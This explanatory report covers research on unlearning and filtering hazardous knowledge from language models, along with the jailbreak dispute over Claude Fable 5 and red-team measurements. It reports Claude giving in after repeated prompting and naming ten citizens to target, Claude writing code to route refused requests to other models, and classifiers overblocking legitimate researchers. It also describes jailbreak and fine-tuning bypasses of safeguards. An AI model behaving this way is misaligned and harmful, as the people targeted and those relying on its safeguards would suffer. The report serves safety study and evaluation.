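Refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights, where an attacker can recover it with a jailbreak or a little retraining. If the knowledge were missing, the attacker would first have to teach it to the model. Researchers have tried to remove the knowledge by unlearning, and to keep models from learning it by filtering the pretraining data.

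### Unlearning by scrambling activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions and an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). It fine-tunes a model on dangerous text, such as the biology papers on which the questions are based, and on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles. It aims to make the model's activations useless on the dangerous text and leave them unchanged on the harmless text.

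The researchers pick a random direction u and multiply it by a number c to get a target, c·u. For each token of dangerous text, the "forget loss" measures how far the activation at one chosen layer is from that target. For each token of harmless text, the "retain loss" measures how far the activation has moved from its value in the original model.

forget loss = average of ‖new activation − c·u‖² over the dangerous text

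retain loss = average of ‖new activation − original activation‖² over the harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, so each loss is a sum of squared differences. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the target was (6, 8), and a dangerous token produced (1, 2). The forget loss would be 25 + 36 = 61, and training would reduce it by pushing the activation towards (6, 8). The number α controls how strongly the method penalises changes to the activations on harmless text. It was 1,200 for one model, so moving those activations by a single unit would add far more than 61 to the total loss.

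RMU training changes the weights of only three layers. Afterwards, the later layers receive roughly the same oversized activation for any dangerous passage and can make little use of it. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
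| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

General knowledge dropped only slightly, but the losses were larger in neighbouring subjects. Mixtral's score on college biology barely changed (82.6% before unlearning, 81.3% after), but its score on ordinary virology fell from 50.0% to 34.3%, and on ordinary computer security from 80.0% to 58.0%. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

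Some of their tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Probes trained to read the right answer from the activations did little better than chance. An automated jailbreak that got an answer out of the original Yi model in under 50 steps produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. But when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before serving the model.

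In the first version of their unlearning method, Li and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. They later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the effect came from making the activations larger. This disrupts the model's processing, but there is little reason to expect that it changes the stored facts.

### Why the test facts must be independent

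The number of training steps a model needs to recover its score doesn't show whether it regained old knowledge or learned the subject again, because nobody knows in advance how many steps either should take. Deeb and Roger therefore tested their retrained models on facts that the retraining didn't help them guess.

Their definition of removal explains why this works. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that differ in no predictable way. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method,

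I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Retraining the model on the dates of other events gives it no information about this one. If it can then answer correctly, the answer must have been in the weights all along. The retraining only undid a general habit of withholding dates.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other methods to Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general-knowledge questions and a version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy with overlapping questions removed. One of the other methods trained the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and the other trained it on wrong answers. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. Their measure was

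recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model. This figure somewhat overstates how much the attacker recovered, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing back to the original score, so most of the knowledge had survived on either measure.

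The researchers also checked that their retraining wasn't teaching the model the answers. They invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen these people and retrained it on some of their birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest. In a harder test, they taught a model the birthdays to 98% accuracy, then trained it to conceal some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%.

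Facts a model had recently learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on the invented birthdays. An unlearning method that works well on facts planted for the experiment may therefore do much worse on facts from pretraining, which include most of what developers want to erase.

A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also relies on independent facts, so it can't easily show whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

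### Eight methods under attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They attacked the resulting models with specially constructed prompts and by tampering with the weights or activations. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly for four of the methods, and a score out of 10 for conversation quality.

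| Version of the model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting gained two points, while tampering gained 40, so someone who tested only with prompts would probably conclude wrongly that the method had removed the knowledge. Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of its apparent unlearning, and the one method that held up had wrecked the model's ability to converse. The fine-tuning attacks took no more than 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points, which is far too little training to teach a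 model biology.

Fine-tuning also gave a fairly cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. It recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as much as a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A company therefore has a reason to try fine-tuning its models even if it never plans to release their weights. All 65 models came from one Llama model, however, and others may behave differently.

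### Leaving the text out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the more expensive approach of filtering the data before training. The researchers, mostly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

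The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, that selects which of the remaining documents to discard. Because the classifier processes so few documents, the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

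The researchers compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weak filter did the same for the main data but used the classifier on the final set, where it dropped only 5%. Neither filter caused a noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

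O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy biology questions. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The 46% also affects how the RMU scores should be interpreted. A model with no training on the subject might still score well above 25% by choosing the longest answer. The unlearned models scored only 31% to 34%, which may reflect damage to their ability to read the questions as well as missing knowledge.

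Filtering made the largest difference under attack. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens), the filtered models were still substantially resistant. This was more than ten times as much training as the best existing safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

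These results are what we should expect if the knowledge is really absent. Distinguishing removal from suppression requires comparison with a model that was never taught the knowledge, and a filtered model is one, at least for the material the filter caught. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, and a few examples that change the model's behavior are not enough.

An attacker may still be able to afford to supply the missing knowledge. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as much text as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, and point out that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost over $200,000 to make. But Li and colleagues give that as the cost of the exam questions, which an attacker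 wouldn't need. The fine-tuning text came from scientific papers. Text that is itself dangerous would presumably be harder to find, although nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker.

The researchers also tried to make the true facts harder to learn by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and adding the false versions to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

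### Filtering by AI companies

Anthropic has run similar experiments with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful text, then pretrained models from scratch without it. This cut the models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% without reducing their useful abilities.

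Filtering lowered the score only from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to a third-party summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. If guessing scores 25%, filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Because the unfiltered model had little of the knowledge and two-thirds of that remained after filtering, this result is much weaker evidence for removal than the one from *Deep Ignorance*.

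According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. These models have up to 120 billion parameters, far more than those in the open experiments. When OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and gave it biology training and a browser, it beat the expert baseline on long-form questions about creating biological threats, which is a reason not to expect too much from filtering. The filter may have missed relevant text, or the browser and extra training may have supplied what the filter removed. Outsiders can't tell how much the filter helped without an unfiltered version of the same model.

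O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

The published evidence on how filtering works as models get larger is encouraging but comes from small models. In Rathi and Radford's tests on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual tokens reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The same paper notes that developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text,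 have made filtering their main safeguard. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Whether the results for language models carry over to biological models is not yet known.

Unlearning research has not moved to much larger models. *Forget What Comes Next*, from November 2026, still uses Zephyr 7B for its tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The open-weight model Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large.

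### Removable parameters and fresh copies

A filter has to label millions of documents correctly, and the developer discovers the filter's mistakes only after paying for a full pretraining run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that is less sensitive to labelling errors. The developer sets aside some of the network's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as covering that subject, the training procedure updates only those parameters. The developer deletes them at the end of training.

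The method also works on some unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters hold most of what the model knows about biology, unlabelled biology text mainly updates them too, because they already handle the subject. In a test on Wikipedia, the researchers tried to remove biology while keeping everything else. Their method gave a better trade-off than filtering out biology articles alone or filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science too. A developer could also keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact and offer it only to vetted users. Removing all of biology from a model trained on an encyclopedia is a much cruder task than separating dangerous virology from useful virology, so the method's value for removing weapons knowledge is still uncertain.

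Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first apply an ordinary unlearning method to a finished model. This mostly keeps the unwanted knowledge out of the model's answers but leaves it in the weights. They then train a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the unlearned one. Because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs, it picks up the useful abilities but little of the unwanted knowledge.

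Starting from new weights is essential. When Lee, Foote and colleagues instead fine-tuned an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, a few steps of further fine-tuning brought the capability back, because the original weights still held it. Training a new copy is expensive, so they also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and training the damaged copy to recover, which kept much of the benefit. Many developers already train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and could add an unlearning step first. But O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

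### Text from a search engine

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Any product that can search the web could retrieve such text itself.

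Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both defences had difficulty answering even when given the summary. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find and read the papers without a model, so the model would add little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers, where a novice may not know what to search for or how to fit the pieces together. In the trial of computer-based biology tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17%. Those models' training data had not been filtered, so the trial doesn't show how much a filtered model would help if it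 were given the papers.

The weakness could even be useful to a company that runs its own models. The company could filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult that database only for vetted researchers.

### Knowledge the model can work out

Capable models may also infer some of what a filter removes, as the chess models did with moves that answer a check. This problem should grow as models get better at reasoning.

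How well filtering works depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that never saw the year an organisation was founded can't deduce it, and many laboratory details are equally arbitrary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents. It should do less to stop a model from working out an approach from general principles. Their experiments can't settle the question, because even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the biology questions and was too weak to do much original reasoning.

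The same distinction may explain why filtering has worked poorly against toxic language. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models that had seen it. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. A filtered model would still need refusal training, since it may try to answer a dangerous question even if it answers badly.

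### The loss of useful science

The same virology helps people design vaccines and weapons. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless science share so many terms and concepts that neither keyword filters nor broad changes to a model's activations can separate them. RMU's effect on ordinary virology is one example. A filter that drops every document with two suspicious terms will also discard much legitimate research, and a test of general knowledge outside biology won't show the loss.

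Unlearning harms legitimate work more in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues think removing a model's knowledge of the history of biological weapons programmes would do little harm to its usefulness in medicine. They are more worried about cybersecurity, where defenders need to know most of what attackers know. They suggest giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved professionals the full one.

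Rathi and Radford accept that filters handle dual-use material badly, and that what users can get the model to do matters most. They still consider filtering the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain so easy to break. They also found that most of the effect of filtering comes early, which suggests that a developer could teach the material back to a filtered model fairly efficiently and offer that version to trusted users. They expect reteaching to remain quite expensive for an attacker.

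*Mark, Don't Erase* labels hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. During an extra stage of pretraining, a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence, so the model learns both the science and which parts of it are dangerous. This could make refusals more precise and leave neighbouring subjects unaffected. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who copied them could try to retrain the model to use it.

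## What was found after release, with Claude Fable 5 as the main case

Claude Fable 5 has the same hacking skills as Claude Mythos 5 because the two models share weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and relied heavily on classifiers to keep those skills from attackers. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could have given the researchers everything they got. To judge that dispute, we need to know what the model can do without its safeguards and how much of that ability the bypass made available.

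### The hacking skills behind the safeguards

Anthropic measured Mythos 5's hacking skills with all safeguards off. It didn't publish separate scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers consistently flagged requests in these tests, and flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. If so, the last column below gives a rough estimate of the safety gap.

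| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a full working exploit for flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| Steps completed towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and using it to alter memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

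The gap is very wide for writing exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack, and narrow for reproducing a flaw somebody has already described. How much a bypass matters therefore depends on which task it unlocks. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the 88.4% success rate doesn't mean Mythos 5 could break into an ordinary user's browser that often.

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but neither it nor any other model the institute has tested completed a similar attack on a network with some basic defences. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them.

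### Two classifiers and a weaker model

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. The system uses both outputs to determine whether to block the exchange.

Two stages can keep false alarms rare while missing few attacks. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. The second classifier then confirms 98% of the harmful ones it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the second classifier's verdict as final:

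harmful exchanges blocked = 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97%

harmless exchanges blocked = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

The second classifier, which is slower and uses more compute, checks only about one exchange in 20. But an attacker needs to evade only one of the two stages.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, along with attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible. When it ran Fable 5 on the Chrome test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but the model had worked for an average of 27 turns before they did. Each attempt could run for 300 turns, so most were probably still far from a finished exploit when they were flagged.

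The classifiers also block a good deal of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, and says this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets through requests in this margin should expose little that is dangerous. Anthropic contrasts such minor jailbreaks with narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

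### The tests before launch

Anthropic wrote a set of attack tasks for its red-teamers, including exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked, rather than that the model lacked the skill. The table shows the main results.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
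|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
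| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |

The 100,000 attempts were less thorough than they sound. Anthropic estimates that they took about 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants had no programming access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They were also attacking a model other than Fable 5, and its probe was trained on that other model's activations. The private bounty used Fable 5, but it was short, and identity checks limited how many people took part.

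The UK institute's testers got further in a few hours than participants did in the whole private bounty, so expertise seems to matter much more than the number of attempts. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Fable 5 therefore resisted known attacks better than new ones from specialists. The institute cautions that its results are interim and that it had to adapt its methods as it went, so the hours it spent are not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models.

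The best comparison between models comes from the automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that could undo a blocked step and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% for Fable 5. This is strong evidence that the new classifiers work better than the old ones. The results are a poor guide to how much an attacker would gain from the 5% of tasks Fable 5 completed, because the attacking model could probably have done many of these tasks by itself.

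Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but never claimed that they were unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if anybody published a universal jailbreak.

### The order of June 12

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, two days after its release, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a Fortune article that draws partly on reporting by Politico, Semafor and Axios. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

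Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and that the order was a last resort. Another official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

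An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it remained unclear whether Amazon had run the tests for that reason or on its own initiative.

Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no prior warning of a national security threat. That account is hard to reconcile with the officials' description of hours of requests. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor couldn't determine the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

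The two sides were already in a legal dispute over the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish".

### What the bypass let through

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest.

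This is good evidence that the answers Amazon received added almost nothing to what attackers could already get, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced in response to more demanding requests. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The bypass would have been far more serious if it had also worked on requests for working exploits like those. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its account doesn't describe an attempt to use the technique on tasks that only those models can do.

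The official's comment to Axios suggests that the administration was thinking about the underlying capability. If so, any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same bypass of a weaker model's, even if the first answers it produced were harmless. Anthropic's own system card already gave some support for this concern, reporting that UK testers had got Fable 5 to take several steps of an attack. But the card had been public since the release, and neither the UK testers nor Amazon's had shown that they could get a complete, Mythos-level attack. Anthropic had the better evidence about the bypass that Amazon reported, but the government was really worried about one that nobody had yet found.

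Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, it agreed that both versions were extremely strong. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at that point.

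The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate would block another 1,000 of every million harmless requests. The benefit is doubtful in this case, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but if it doesn't, the attacker gets much the same answer.

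### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was harder to settle because AI companies had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first two of its four proposed criteria concern what the attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The Amazon report might score as follows, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scale and scores are illustrations and do not come from Anthropic.

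| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets help that existing tools and weaker models can't give | Weaker models gave the same help | 1 |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but mostly one kind of task | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little effort | It took a series of prompts, and only one flaw came with exploit code | 2 |
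| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | Expert researchers found it within two days; use by others is unconfirmed | 3 |

The first score is the best supported because Anthropic tested it directly. The last score could be too low if the government was right about the Chinese-linked group.

Anthropic's June proposal doesn't include a formula for combining the four scores, and the choice of formula affects how jailbreaks rank. The Amazon report's scores add up to 8 out of 20. A hypothetical jailbreak that lets experts do something no other tool can, but only for one task, after weeks of work, and using a technique few people could discover, would score 5, 1, 1 and 1, which also adds up to 8. Multiplying the scores is worse, because it gives 12 for the Amazon report and only 5 for the hypothetical jailbreak, which is arguably more dangerous in the hands of a government.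 It would make more sense to treat capability gain as a ceiling, so that a jailbreak offering nothing new could never rate as severe, however easy it was to use.

Scores also go out of date, because capability gain falls as weaker models improve and discoverability jumps when somebody publishes the technique. They reflect only what testers have managed so far, so a technique tried on only a few tasks may turn out to be broader than it looked.

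### Biology research on older Claude models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the misuse it describes involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicitly training another model on Claude's output. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

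Five of the cases concern biology. In the first, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for routing biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

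In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This supports the use of classifiers, but Anthropic made that assessment itself, without a control group.

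The classifiers mostly let the other three projects through. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two projects concerned venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifiers worked as designed, since Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were working scientists studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably infer a user's intentions in such technical subjects.

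None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic says it doesn't claim the scientists intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) that studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because they all occur naturally and threaten public health. Armies also fund research to protect their own troops. Scientists might hide their location because their work is secret, or just because they live in blocked countries and want the best tools. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

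The cases show that experienced researchers thought access to Claude was worth considerable trouble, and that it could do much of their desk work. The cases don't show whether Claude made any experiment more likely to succeed. Finding that out would take an uplift trial.

Outside biology, some users got what they wanted by asking again. Anthropic describes a user linked to China's local security services who asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target, so it had been able to do the work when it refused. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. These users had older models with weaker safeguards, like those that completed most of the hacking tasks Anthropic's automated attacker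 tried to get from them.

### Cisco's tests of long conversations

In July 2026, researchers at the networking company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), a Next Web article based on a Wall Street Journal report. Cisco tested the models' safeguards but did not measure how much the information would help someone make a weapon. Claude also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so its safeguards were too strict for some users as well as too loose for others.

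The success rate of up to 88% in the article's headline appears to come from an earlier Cisco study that was not about biological weapons. That study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 closed models on 2,006 single requests each and on a total of 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several turns. Success rates for the adaptive attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Three of the models show how much results can differ between the two kinds of test.

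| Model | Single requests | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Some of the increase may come from repeated tries alone. If each longer attack amounted to five independent tries at the single-request rate, it would succeed about 10% of the time against Opus 4.5, close to the measured figure. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 13%, about half of what Cisco found, so adapting to the model's replies probably helped there. But longer attacks worked less well against Amazon's Nova Lite, which resisted them almost 35 percentage points more often than single requests.

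Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of the longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. Reasoning usually makes a model more capable, so the drop is much more likely to reflect a change in the model's willingness to help than a loss of capability. Testing only with reasoning on would have given a very different picture of safety from testing only with it off, although users see both as the same product.

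Conley and Chang tested the models without the extra filters and instructions that a finished product may have, so their rates don't describe ChatGPT or Claude as most people use them. Their requests also covered a broad range of bad behaviour. For single requests, the weakest areas included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a model that produces profanity on request is not necessarily useful to a bioweapons programme.

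### Open-weight and closed models compared

Attackers who meet a refusal can try another model. To measure how much difference this makes for hacking, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, sent 1,849 single requests to six models in September 2026. People wrote the requests, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and a language model judged whether each answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such an answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

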